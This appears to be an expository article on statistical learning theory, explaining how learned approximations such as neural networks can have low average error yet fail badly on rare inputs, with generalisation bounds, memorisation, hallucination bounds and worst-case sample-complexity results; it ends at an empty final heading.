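# Whether learned approximations can match a target function on rare inputs

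## Average error, worst-case error and what counts as a rare input

In supervised learning, a program uses a collection of inputs paired with correct outputs to produce a function that gives an output for every possible input, including ones not in the collection. Spam filters and image classifiers are built this way. Such a function can match the correct rule on nearly all the inputs it receives and still be badly wrong on a few. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies learning from samples, offers strong guarantees about accuracy on most inputs but much weaker ones about accuracy on the rest.

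Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The *domain*, X, is the set of all possible combinations of colour and softness. The textbook assumes that there is a *target function*, f, which correctly assigns 1 to every tasty papaya and 0 to the rest. This is the input-output rule that the model should reproduce. Some combinations are far more common in the market than others, and the *input distribution*, D, gives the probability of each. The newcomer knows neither f nor D, and has only a finite list of papayas that were picked at random and tasted. From that list, a learning program must produce a function h, the *learned approximation*, to use in place of f.

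A *loss function* ℓ(ŷ, y) measures how bad it is to output ŷ when the right answer is y. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For predicted numbers, the loss might be the squared difference between ŷ and y. Sometimes an input has no single right answer. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet therefore use a benchmark function that gives the output with the lowest average loss at each input. This function can serve as the target.

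The model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numerical parameters, w. Gradient descent starts from some initial w and computes the average loss over the n training examples, along with the gradient of that average, which is the direction in which a small change to w would raise the loss fastest. It then moves w a small step the opposite way: w ← w − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f_w is the network with parameters w and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this until the loss stops falling or the allotted computing time runs out. Stochastic gradient descent needs less computation per step because it uses a single random example each time. With either method, an input that makes up a billionth of the training data gets a billionth of the weight in the average, and an input missing from the data gets none. The network still produces an output for a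 missing input, but that output depends on parameters fitted to other inputs.

### Expected error and uniform error

The *expected error* of h is its average loss over inputs drawn from a stated distribution:

L_D(h) = E_{x∼D} [ ℓ(h(x), f(x)) ]

Under the zero-one loss this is the probability of a wrong answer, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also write as D({x : h(x) ≠ f(x)}), the total probability of the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. The *uniform error*, or worst-case error, is the largest loss anywhere in the domain:

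L_max(h) = sup_{x∈X} ℓ(h(x), f(x))

The supremum (sup) equals the maximum when one exists. The distribution D appears only in the expected error, so changing D can change a model's expected error but not its uniform error on a given domain.

The maximum error depends on which inputs are counted, and that is partly a matter of choice. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, take the maximum over the support of D, roughly the inputs that D can produce. Taking it over the whole domain is stricter, and the difference matters when a model receives an input that its training distribution could not have produced.

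Two functions on short strings of bits are enough to pull the measures apart. Take as inputs all strings of 30 bits, of which there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824. Let the target function f output 1 on one particular string, s, and 0 on every other. Let the learned approximation h output 0 on every string without exception. The two disagree on s alone. If D is uniform, so that every string is equally likely, then

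L_D(h) = 1 × 2⁻³⁰ + 0 × (1 − 2⁻³⁰) ≈ 0.00000000093,

or about one in a billion. The uniform error is the loss at s, which is 1, and the zero-one loss cannot go higher. It is a harsh measure: a function that got every single string wrong would have the same uniform error as h.

Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the mistake. A million random test strings have about a one in a thousand chance of including s, and it takes about 744 million to reach an even chance. Uesato and colleagues note more generally that random samples give an estimate of the average but not of the maximum. Computing the maximum naively requires searching the whole input space, whose size can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. It also requires the right answer at each point, which the model was supposed to supply.

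A small expected error only weakly limits the worst-case error. If inputs are 30-bit strings drawn uniformly at random, a wrong answer on any one string adds 2⁻³⁰ to the expected error, so only an expected error below 2⁻³⁰ rules out all mistakes. Each extra bit of input halves that threshold, and 30 bits is less than four characters of plain text.

The function f is more contrived than anything people train models on, but a milder version of the gap also appears in ordinary curve fitting. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 random points of the curve log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), for x between 0 and 1. The curve's values run from roughly −1 to 2. The average absolute error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost seventy times as much. This is one network and one curve, so it doesn't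 show how common such gaps are, and an error of 0.19 is much less severe than the total failure at s.

### Improbable inputs, inputs outside the distribution, and inputs found by search

People call an input rare for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse when discussing rare errors. The mildest case is an input that the training distribution can produce but seldom does. If its probability is p, a sample needs about 1/p examples before one can expect to see it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that test accuracy only estimates expected loss, so a predictor can be far off in low-probability regions and still score well.

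Low probability alone does not make an input hard. In the 30-bit example, every string is as improbable as s, and h is right on all the others. Almost every new photograph is different from any taken before, and image classifiers handle most of them. The string s is hard because the answers on the other strings carry no information about the answer on s. When the rarity of an error matters, the relevant quantities are usually the total probability of the region where the model fails and how much can be inferred about that region from the rest of the data.

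Other inputs have probability zero under the training distribution. More samples from that distribution would never include them, and the model's errors on them, however large, add nothing to its expected error under that distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) mentions vision models that recognise insects in natural images but may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background, because training has tied the label "insect" to foliage. In practice, it is hard to tell zero probability from a very small one. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, and a dataset of a million images will look much the same whether beetles on bathroom tiles had probability zero or one in a trillion.

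Some rare inputs turn up because a person or a program searches for them. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes and match human performance on average. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which an agent was very likely to fail, but a search aimed at failures did. The agents kept failing on these mazes even after the researchers simplified them by removing many of the walls. These researchers were testing their own systems. Attackers can also search for inputs on which a model errs, and many adversarial examples are found this way. A program that generates thousands of candidates and keeps whichever one a model scores highest is also searching, and the candidate it keeps has a good chance of being one the model overrates.

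The average error rate is not a useful guide to how soon a failure will occur when inputs come from a search, which can end at an improbable input or one outside the training distribution. If one input in a billion produces an error, random sampling takes about a billion tries to hit one. A search may need far fewer, depending on what the searcher knows. Someone who could only check the 30-bit strings one at a time, comparing h with f, would need about 537 million tries on average to find s, but someone who could read the code of f and saw a line comparing the input with s would need only one.

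### Where the deviations come from

A learned approximation can differ from its target because the model cannot represent the target, because the data do not determine it, or because training stops too early. Bottou and Bousquet turn this into an equation. Let F be the class of all functions that the model can compute under some setting of its parameters. Let f_F be the member of F with the lowest expected error, f_n the member with the lowest average loss on the n training examples, and h the function that training actually returns. With L for expected error and f for the target,

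L(h) − L(f) = [L(f_F) − L(f)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(h) − L(f_n)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the *approximation error*, the *estimation error* and the *optimisation error*. Bottou and Bousquet average each of them over the random choice of training set.

Approximation error remains when no function in the class fits the target. A model that can read only the first ten bits of each string cannot single out s, no matter what data it is trained on or for how long.

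Estimation error comes from the finite sample. If the training strings don't include s, then f and the all-zero function fit them equally well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a more extreme example, a predictor that gives the known label for every papaya already tasted and labels all others "not tasty". It makes no mistakes on the training examples, but on an island where half the papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, it is wrong half the time.

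Optimisation error arises when training stops before reaching the best fit to the data. Suppose a training set of a billion strings does include s. A mistake on s adds one billionth to the average loss, so a training run that stops once the average falls below one millionth may never correct it.

Reducing one of these errors often increases another. Bottou and Bousquet observe that, for a given number of examples, a larger class of functions has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. When computing time limits training, optimising less exactly and processing more examples can reduce the total error.

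Much of the theory leaves optimisation out. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review two broad approaches to neural networks that assume an optimisation error of zero, as if training always found the best fit, and then a smaller body of work that covers all three errors for networks with a special parallel structure. They also define optimisation error as a gap in training loss, which can never be negative. Bottou and Bousquet's version is a gap in expected error, and that one can be: stopping early sometimes gives a function that does better on new inputs than the exact best fit would. Maier and colleagues, who use the expected-error version, state that all three terms are at least zero, and for the optimisation term this is not true in general. Their broader conclusion is that a trained model in realistic conditions almost surely departs from the optimum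 somewhere. I

t survives the correction, since an exact cancellation would be a fluke, but it leaves open on how many inputs the model departs and how badly. They also keep apart a further problem, that the training objective may fail to express what the developer wants. A model free of all three errors would still have that one.

Every term in the equation is an average over D, so it does not show where the errors occur. Under the zero-one loss, an excess error of 0.001 could come from mistakes scattered across the whole domain or from complete failure on one type of input that appears once in a thousand.

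The question became contested in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because a single error by a powerful system might do enormous harm. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that training for good average performance can fail to control the probability of such errors. In a 2018 exchange, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether safety requires a model to match its target function everywhere or only to avoid irreversible errors.

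## What generalisation bounds say about rare inputs

A *generalisation bound* is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the expected error of a learned approximation, given its performance on the training data and some measure of how many functions the learning program could choose from. The simplest bound has a short derivation, which shows where the bound stops accounting for rare inputs.

Let H be a finite class of functions that contains the target function f. A program receives m independent draws from D, each with the answer that f gives, and returns any function in H that gets all m right. Call a function bad if its probability of error on an input from D is ε or more. A bad function gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any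 of them survives all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ as long as

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With the required number of examples, m, the program returns a function whose expected error is below ε, except in a fraction δ of training samples. Theorists call such guarantees *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, and call m the sample complexity.

Suppose H contains 2¹⁰⁰ functions, one for every 100-bit code, and take δ = 0.01 and ε = one in a million. Then ln|H| is 69.3, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and m is about 74 million, which is tiny compared with the roughly 10³⁰ functions in H. Squaring the size of the class less than doubles m, to 143 million. Demanding greater accuracy can increase m far more. With the original H and an ε of one in a billion, the program needs 74 billion examples.

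The guarantee allows h to be wrong on every input in any set whose total probability is below ε. If the inputs are equally likely 30-bit strings, h can be wrong on any 1,073 of them and still have an expected error below one in a million. A sample of 74 million strings has a 93% chance of missing the string s on which the all-zero function fails. To rule out every mistake, ε must be 2⁻³⁰. The formula then gives a sample size of 79 billion, about 74 times the number of entries in a complete table of the function's values.

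A better proof would not close this gap, because even if H contained only f and the all-zero function, no learning program could tell from the data which was correct until s appeared in the sample.

### Infinite classes and large networks

The weights of a neural network can take infinitely many values, so ln|H| is infinite and the formula gives no useful bound. But many settings of the weights give identical answers on any particular m inputs, so a bound can instead depend on how many different patterns of answers the class can produce on m inputs.

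A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers on that set. Its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, rules on a number line that answer yes above some threshold and no below it shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives yes for the smaller number and no for the larger. So d is 1, and on n points these rules produce only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible patterns. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a starting point for *On Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Usvyatsov, 2019), generalises this to any class with finite VC dimension d, which produces at most on the order of n^d patterns. In the sample complexity, d then replaces ln|H|, up to logarithmic factors. The bound still divides by ε, and a rule can still satisfy it while being wrong on every input in a set whose total probability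 is below ε.

Usvyatsov notes that for a network with W weights, d can be of order W log W, W² or even W⁴, depending on the function each unit computes. He uses a related measure to derive a sample complexity close to linear in W. Even if W/ε examples were enough, a yes-or-no classifier with 124 million weights would need 124 trillion to reach an error of one in a million.

Networks with far more parameters than training examples often do well on new inputs, and the classical theory doesn't explain why. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) demonstrated the problem by replacing the labels in CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, with random ones. The same training procedure, with the same settings, still fitted the training set perfectly, but the error on new images rose to 90%, the level of random guessing. A bound that depends only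 on the class of functions and the number of examples must cover both random and true labels, so it can't guarantee a gap between training and test error of less than 90 percentage points for either.

One response was to base bounds on the network that training finds, for instance on how far its weights have moved from their starting values. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested bounds of this kind on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by more than half but made the bounds almost five times looser. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

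The same work contains a more basic negative result about uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these bounds. The technique requires training error and expected error to be close for every function in a class at once, so "uniform" refers to functions rather than inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which gradient descent reliably finds classifiers with expected error of at most ε. They proved that uniform convergence gives a bound no better than 1 − ε even when the class contains only these classifiers, which is the most favourable case for the technique. This implies that there are training sets on which one of these accurate classifiers gets nearly every example wrong, even though the inputs it misclassifies have tiny total probability. The paper describes decision boundaries that are largely simple but have "microscopic complexities". These are constructed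 cases, and the proof does not cover training with explicit penalties on large weights.

### Bounds based on compression

More useful bounds treat functions unequally. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let h use up a share P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from the resulting inequality:

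R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

R(h) is the expected loss, R̂(h) the average training loss, and Δ the width of the range in which the loss can fall. The target does not have to be in the class. The usual choice gives a function that can be stored in C bits a weight P(h) of about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is roughly C ln 2. A network with billions of parameters can then count as simple if it compresses well. Because of the square root, high accuracy requires many examples. For a 100-bit function with δ = 0.01 and a zero-one loss, reducing the second term to one in a million takes about 37 trillion examples.

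A bound is *vacuous* if random guessing would satisfy it. Lotfi and colleagues obtained what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in a highly compressible form. The bound on its rate of wrong next-token predictions was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound for the ordinary, uncompressed model was vacuous, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

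The small number of independent documents was part of the difficulty. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead, and their largest dataset had 1.2 trillion. Meta's LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bits per parameter, then had an error bound of 47.5%. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version was 58.3%, because its larger compressed size outweighed its better predictions. Both models write good text despite these bounds. Counting tokens also narrowed the claim, because the bound applies only to new draws of the next token in contexts from the dataset and does not cover new contexts.

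Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level argument by accounting for how much the loss varies. They measure loss in nats, as −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In their illustrative calculation, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound adds about 1.8, while guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. When they evaluated the bound on the open Pythia models, it improved with model size.

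This loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. To get a finite Δ, Finzi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing. In their example, guessing makes up about 10% of the mixture, which limits the loss to about 13 nats on any token in any context. This is a worst-case guarantee, but random guessing alone would guarantee a lower maximum loss.

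Newer compression methods further tighten bounds on the average. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a student model proposes its own training samples and a stronger teacher selects among them. Anyone who knows the starting point and the selections can rebuild the student, so only the selections need to be stored. For models trained with the best balance of size and data, this takes about one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds for models with billions of parameters are better than those from storing weights at low precision, even if we assume that low precision loses no accuracy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression to training after pretraining, where only the change from the pretrained model needs to be described.

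A developer who only wants to know the average error can measure it on held-out data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) points out that a bound from held-out data depends on the measured error and the number of examples, not on how compressible the model is. Compression bounds are more interesting as an explanation of why the average error is low. Neither kind of bound helps much with rare inputs, because even a perfectly tight one bounds only the average error.

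### Estimating what the data have missed

We can sometimes estimate the probability that the next input is one not seen in training. Suppose a naturalist records 1,000 birds and 30 species appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is 30/1,000, or 3%.

A species with probability p appears exactly once among n birds with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all species gives the expected number of species seen exactly once, and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). This is also the probability that the nth bird belongs to a species not seen among the first n − 1.

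The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen categories is less reliable when that probability is tiny. Suppose a million 30-bit strings are drawn uniformly at random and each is classed as either "s", one particular string, or "not s". If s never appears, no category has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The true probability is about one in a billion, so the absolute error is negligible but the relative error is 100%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can get the ratio of estimated to true probability right for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

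A model can also be right about inputs it hasn't seen. For photographs the estimate is close to 100%, yet image classifiers label most new photographs correctly. We can use the estimate to predict errors only if we also assume something about which unseen inputs the model can infer from those it has seen.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes such an assumption. He treats each class of images as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. All members of a subpopulation share a label, and for many subpopulations the learner can't predict that label without seeing an example from it. A learner *memorises* the label of an example if it gets that label right when the example is in the training set and would probably get it wrong otherwise.

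If a subpopulation has only one example in a training set of size n, it might have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case fitting the example will help with others like it, or it might be an extreme outlier that will never recur. A learner can't tell these cases apart from one example, so the best policy is to memorise the example in both. Feldman proves that the expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons (examples that are the only one from their subpopulation) that the learner fails to fit, where τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In his example there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points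 above the optimum. The optimum is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

That 15% is the more important number for rare inputs. Each missing subpopulation is very improbable, but together they produce a substantial error rate that no learner in the model can avoid with the same data. Memorising singletons helps only with subpopulations that have already appeared once. It can also do harm, since a learner that memorises a mislabelled singleton will tend to repeat the mistake on similar inputs.

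As evidence, Feldman cites training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example, and so can't memorise individual labels. On a dataset of house numbers, a model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without the restriction. This fits the theory, although privacy methods may also lose accuracy for other reasons. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. The assumption that rare labels are unpredictable is probably too strong in some cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle combinations it has not seen.

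Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use singletons to derive a lower limit on the rate at which language models state plausible falsehoods. Each prompt in their model, such as a request for someone's birthday, has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples N. They prove that, with probability at least 99%,

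err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

Here err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, c, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, it compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training distribution.

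The Good–Turing argument uses the singleton rate, sr, to estimate how often a prompt calls for an answer that never appeared in training. A calibrated model answers these prompts about as often as the training text does, and it will nearly always be wrong because it has 365 dates to choose from. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. The formula's correction terms lower that figure, especially for smaller training sets. With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18% for a hundred million training examples, but only about 8% for a million.

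The proof also assumes error-free training data, a single way of writing each fact, and the same distribution of prompts in training and use. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The assumption that answers are arbitrary is more restrictive. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the theory applies to facts like a novel's year of publication, which a model can learn only by observation, and not to facts that follow from underlying rules. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

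The limit also does not apply to every finished model. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact makes no errors of this kind, but it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for *base models*, which have learned to match the distribution of text and have had no further training.

### The preference for simple functions

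The finite-class bound holds even for the worst function that fits the data, but training may not return that function. If networks tend to learn simple functions, they may learn the rule behind the examples and apply it correctly to inputs on which the bound allows errors.

There is good evidence for part of this. Qiu and colleagues find that, at equal loss, larger models compress to smaller sizes despite having more parameters. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on random number sequences and on sequences generated by short formulas, then stored the weights at lower and lower precision. As precision fell, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much faster. Regularities therefore seem to take up less room in a network than isolated facts do. This helps explain why a network that could fit random labels still does well when the labels follow a pattern.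 It also explains why a network can succeed on individual inputs that are extremely improbable, if they follow the same pattern as the rest.

But this preference for simple functions does not prevent networks from learning complex ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if networks could effectively represent only simple functions, training on random labels would leave a high training error, whereas it leaves almost none. Finzi and colleagues also concede that their argument shows that a trained model has low information content but does not explain why.

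More importantly for rare inputs, the simplest function that fits the data may be the wrong one. In the 30-bit example, a description of the target has to include the 30 bits of s, while a description of the all-zero function does not. A learner that always chose the simplest function consistent with its data would therefore return the all-zero function, and get s wrong, until s appeared in the sample.

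Compression bounds do little to rule out the opposite case, in which the target has no exceptions but the learned function has one. If each of the 2¹⁰⁰ functions in the class can be altered to give the wrong answer on any one 30-bit string, the class grows to at most about 2¹³⁰ functions. The number of examples needed for an error below one in a million then rises from 74 million to 95 million. An isolated exception adds only about 30 bits to a function's description, which is negligible for a large model.

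In some classes, two functions cannot differ on only a few inputs. A *parity function* outputs 1 if the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so if the target is a parity function, any parity function with an expected error below one half matches it on every string. There are 2³⁰ parity functions on 30-bit strings, and the finite-class bound shows that 51 random examples are enough to determine the target on all of the roughly one billion strings with 99% probability. This works because the target is known to be a parity function and the program searches only parity functions. The image networks that fitted random labels are not restricted in this way, and could change their answers on individual training images while keeping their answers on the others.

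## Approximating a function everywhere, and learning to do so from samples

Fifty-one examples can settle a parity function everywhere because the class of parity functions is so restricted. Neural networks are far more flexible, and the *universal approximation theorem* describes how flexible. Take a continuous target function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as [0,1]^d, the set of all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. For any tolerance ε > 0, however small, some network with a single hidden layer satisfies

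|f(x) − Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)| < ε for every x in the set.

Each term in the sum is one hidden unit, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant bⱼ and applies a fixed *activation function* σ. The theorem holds for every continuous σ that is not a polynomial, including the common choice ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The theorem concerns uniform error, so a large enough network can make the approximation error negligible at every input, not only on average. But it only proves that such a network exists. It doesn't give how many units the network needs or imply that gradient descent, or any other procedure that works from a finite sample, will find the right weights.

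If the target has one input and we can look up its values, we can easily build the network by hand. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal parts and join the target's values at the division points with straight lines. A network with N ReLU units can reproduce this zigzag exactly, because each unit can change the slope at one point. If the target is never steeper than K, the zigzag is within K/(2N) of it everywhere. The curve log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) from the first section has a slope of at most 34, so 1,700 units are enough to keep the error within 0.01.

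Unless the target's slope has a known limit, no finite number of samples can guarantee a close match everywhere, because the target could rise to any height between two sample points. Networks can represent every continuous target, including ones with such spikes, so a finite sample cannot show which network is the right one.

### How many samples a guarantee requires

Limits on a network's size and weights also limit how sharply its output can change. Berner and colleagues calculated how many samples a learner needs under such limits. Their target can be any function on [0,1]^d that a ReLU network computes with L layers, at most 3d units per layer and coefficients no larger than c. The learner knows this class of functions, has unlimited computing power and receives the target's exact value at m points of its choice. It must return a function with a uniform error of at most ε for every target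 in the class. Because the class contains the target and computing power is unlimited, any remaining error is estimation error.

The main theorem is that every such learner needs

m ≥ (Ω / 32d)^d · ε^(−d)

samples. The value of Ω depends on how one measures the coefficients. The theorem uses the ℓ^q norm of each layer's coefficients, which for q = 2 is the square root of the sum of their squares and for q = ∞ is the largest absolute value among them:

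Ω = c^L · d^(1−2/q) / (8 · 3^(2/q)) if q ≤ 2

Ω = c^L · (3d)^((L−1)(1−2/q)) / 48 if q ≥ 2

For q = ∞ and ε = 1/1024, the bound simplifies to m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)). Berner and colleagues point out that with 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2, m has to exceed the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The formula gives about 10¹⁶⁰, while the usual estimate for atoms is around 10⁸⁰. These networks are tiny by modern standards, with at most 11,116 coefficients each.

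Because of the factor ε^(−d), halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 2^d, which is 32,768 for 15 inputs. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that depends on ε in the same way, using a crude method that evaluates the target on a regular grid and answers every query with the value from the grid cell that contains it. A better algorithm might reduce the number of samples by a factor that doesn't depend on ε, but it can't improve the exponent.

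This is a limit on information, so neither a faster computer nor a better optimiser would help. Either might help with the computational difficulty of training a network, which other work has shown can be hard.

### A spike between the samples

The proof relies on small networks whose output is zero everywhere except in one small cube, where it rises to a peak.

Start with a single coordinate x and a centre y. The expression ½ReLU(x − y + 1/M) − ReLU(x − y) is zero until x reaches y − 1/M, climbs to 1/(2M) at x = y, and then falls, crossing zero at y + 1/M. Multiplying it by 2M gives a tent, Λ, with a peak of 1. To combine d tents, one for each coordinate, take

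ReLU(Λ₁(x₁) + … + Λ_d(x_d) − (d − 1)).

No tent is higher than 1, so the sum exceeds d − 1 only if every tent is positive, which means every coordinate is within 1/M of its centre. The result is a spike of height 1 that is zero outside a cube of side 2/M. It takes two hidden layers with at most 3d units each, and any further layers can make it taller.

Dividing each side of [0,1]^d into k equal parts gives k^d cells. If k^d is greater than m, at least one cell has no sample point inside it, and a spike with M = 2k fits into that cell. Every sample is then zero, so the learner gets the same data, and returns the same answer, whether the target is this spike, the same spike upside down or the zero function. If the spike has height h, that answer must be wrong by at least h at the centre of the cell for at least one of the upright and inverted spikes.

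Because the coefficients are limited, narrower spikes must be lower. The networks in the class can produce a spike of height λ/(dM), where λ depends on the depth, the width and the limit on the coefficients. Setting this height equal to ε, with M = 2k, gives k = λ/(2dε). A learner therefore needs on the order of (λ/(2dε))^d samples, which gives the exponent −d.

The word "spike" is a little misleading when there are many inputs, because a spike can have a tiny volume without being narrow in any direction. With 15 inputs, dividing each input's range into four parts gives 4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824 cells, so a billion samples must leave at least 73 million of them empty. A spike that fills one empty cell takes up less than a billionth of the volume but covers a quarter of the range of every input.

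Choosing each sample point based on earlier results, as in *active learning*, doesn't help here. As long as every value so far is zero, the learner picks the same next point that it would pick if the target were zero everywhere. We can therefore run the learner on the zero function, note which m points it picks, and put the spike in a cell that they all miss. If we make the cells slightly smaller, at least half of them contain no sample, so a learner that picks points at random still misses the spike at least half the time on average. Measuring the target's slope at each point doesn't help either, because the spike is flat outside its own cube.

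*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives a version of the proof that places a single spike at random, instead of after seeing where the samples are, which might seem unfair. Suppose a cube around each of N sample points extends N^(−1/d)/4 from its centre in each direction. Together these cubes have a volume of at most 2^(−d), so a random centre falls outside all of them with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−d), and a spike of that size then touches no sample point. The proof needs only a probability of one half, and with 15 inputs (d = 15) the probability is more than 99.99%.

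### Average error needs far fewer samples

Missing a spike barely affects the average error, as with the string s in the 30-bit example, so the number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially. Berner and colleagues cite a standard result that about D/ε² samples are enough for a mean squared error of ε for classes of bounded functions with finite *pseudodimension* D, a counterpart of the VC dimension for numerical outputs. Under this guarantee, halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as many samples regardless of the number of inputs, whereas halving the uniform error with 15 inputs takes at least 32,768 times as many.

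Grohs and colleagues cover the measures in between. The L^p error is the average of |error|^p, raised to the power 1/p, so a larger p gives more weight to large errors and p = ∞ gives the uniform error. They consider targets that are very easy to represent: for every n, a network with n nonzero weights, none larger than 1, comes within n^(−α) of the target everywhere. They then ask for the largest β such that some learner can guarantee an L^p error proportional to N^(−β) from N samples, and prove that

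β ≤ 1/p + 1/d

no matter how large α is. For the uniform error, this leaves at most 1/d. Take α = 2 and 15 inputs. A network needs only about three times as many weights to reduce the uniform error tenfold, but a learner that has to guarantee the same reduction from samples needs, in the long run, at least 10¹⁵ times as many of them. Grohs and colleagues call this the *theory-to-practice gap*.

The gap is even wider in *operator learning*, where each input is itself a function, such as the initial temperature at every point of a metal plate. A function can vary in infinitely many independent ways, so d is effectively infinite. Grohs and colleagues show that no positive β is possible for the uniform error in this setting.

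Experiments also show large differences between average and uniform error, although not always for the reason in the theorem. The network from the first section that was trained on 1,000 random points of a curve had a largest error of 0.19, even though the sample contained enough information for a much smaller one. Joining 1,000 evenly spaced points on the same curve with straight lines would give a largest error of about 0.0003. Random points leave wider gaps, but even across a gap of 0.0075, roughly the largest to expect, a straight line would be off by less than 0.02.

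Berner and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments that is closer to the theorem. They created 40 teacher networks with random weights and trained student networks to imitate them, using between 100 and 100,000 samples of one or three inputs. Over 8,640 training runs, there was a clear gap between the average and largest errors, and with one input the largest error seemed to stop improving as the sample grew. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about 11 times the average, because the teacher had spikes between the sample points. The teachers weren't designed to be difficult, which suggests that spikes can also occur outside the proof. However, the results are for the worst of the 40 teachers, and networks with random weights may be unlike the targets people care about.

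### Targets that escape the bound

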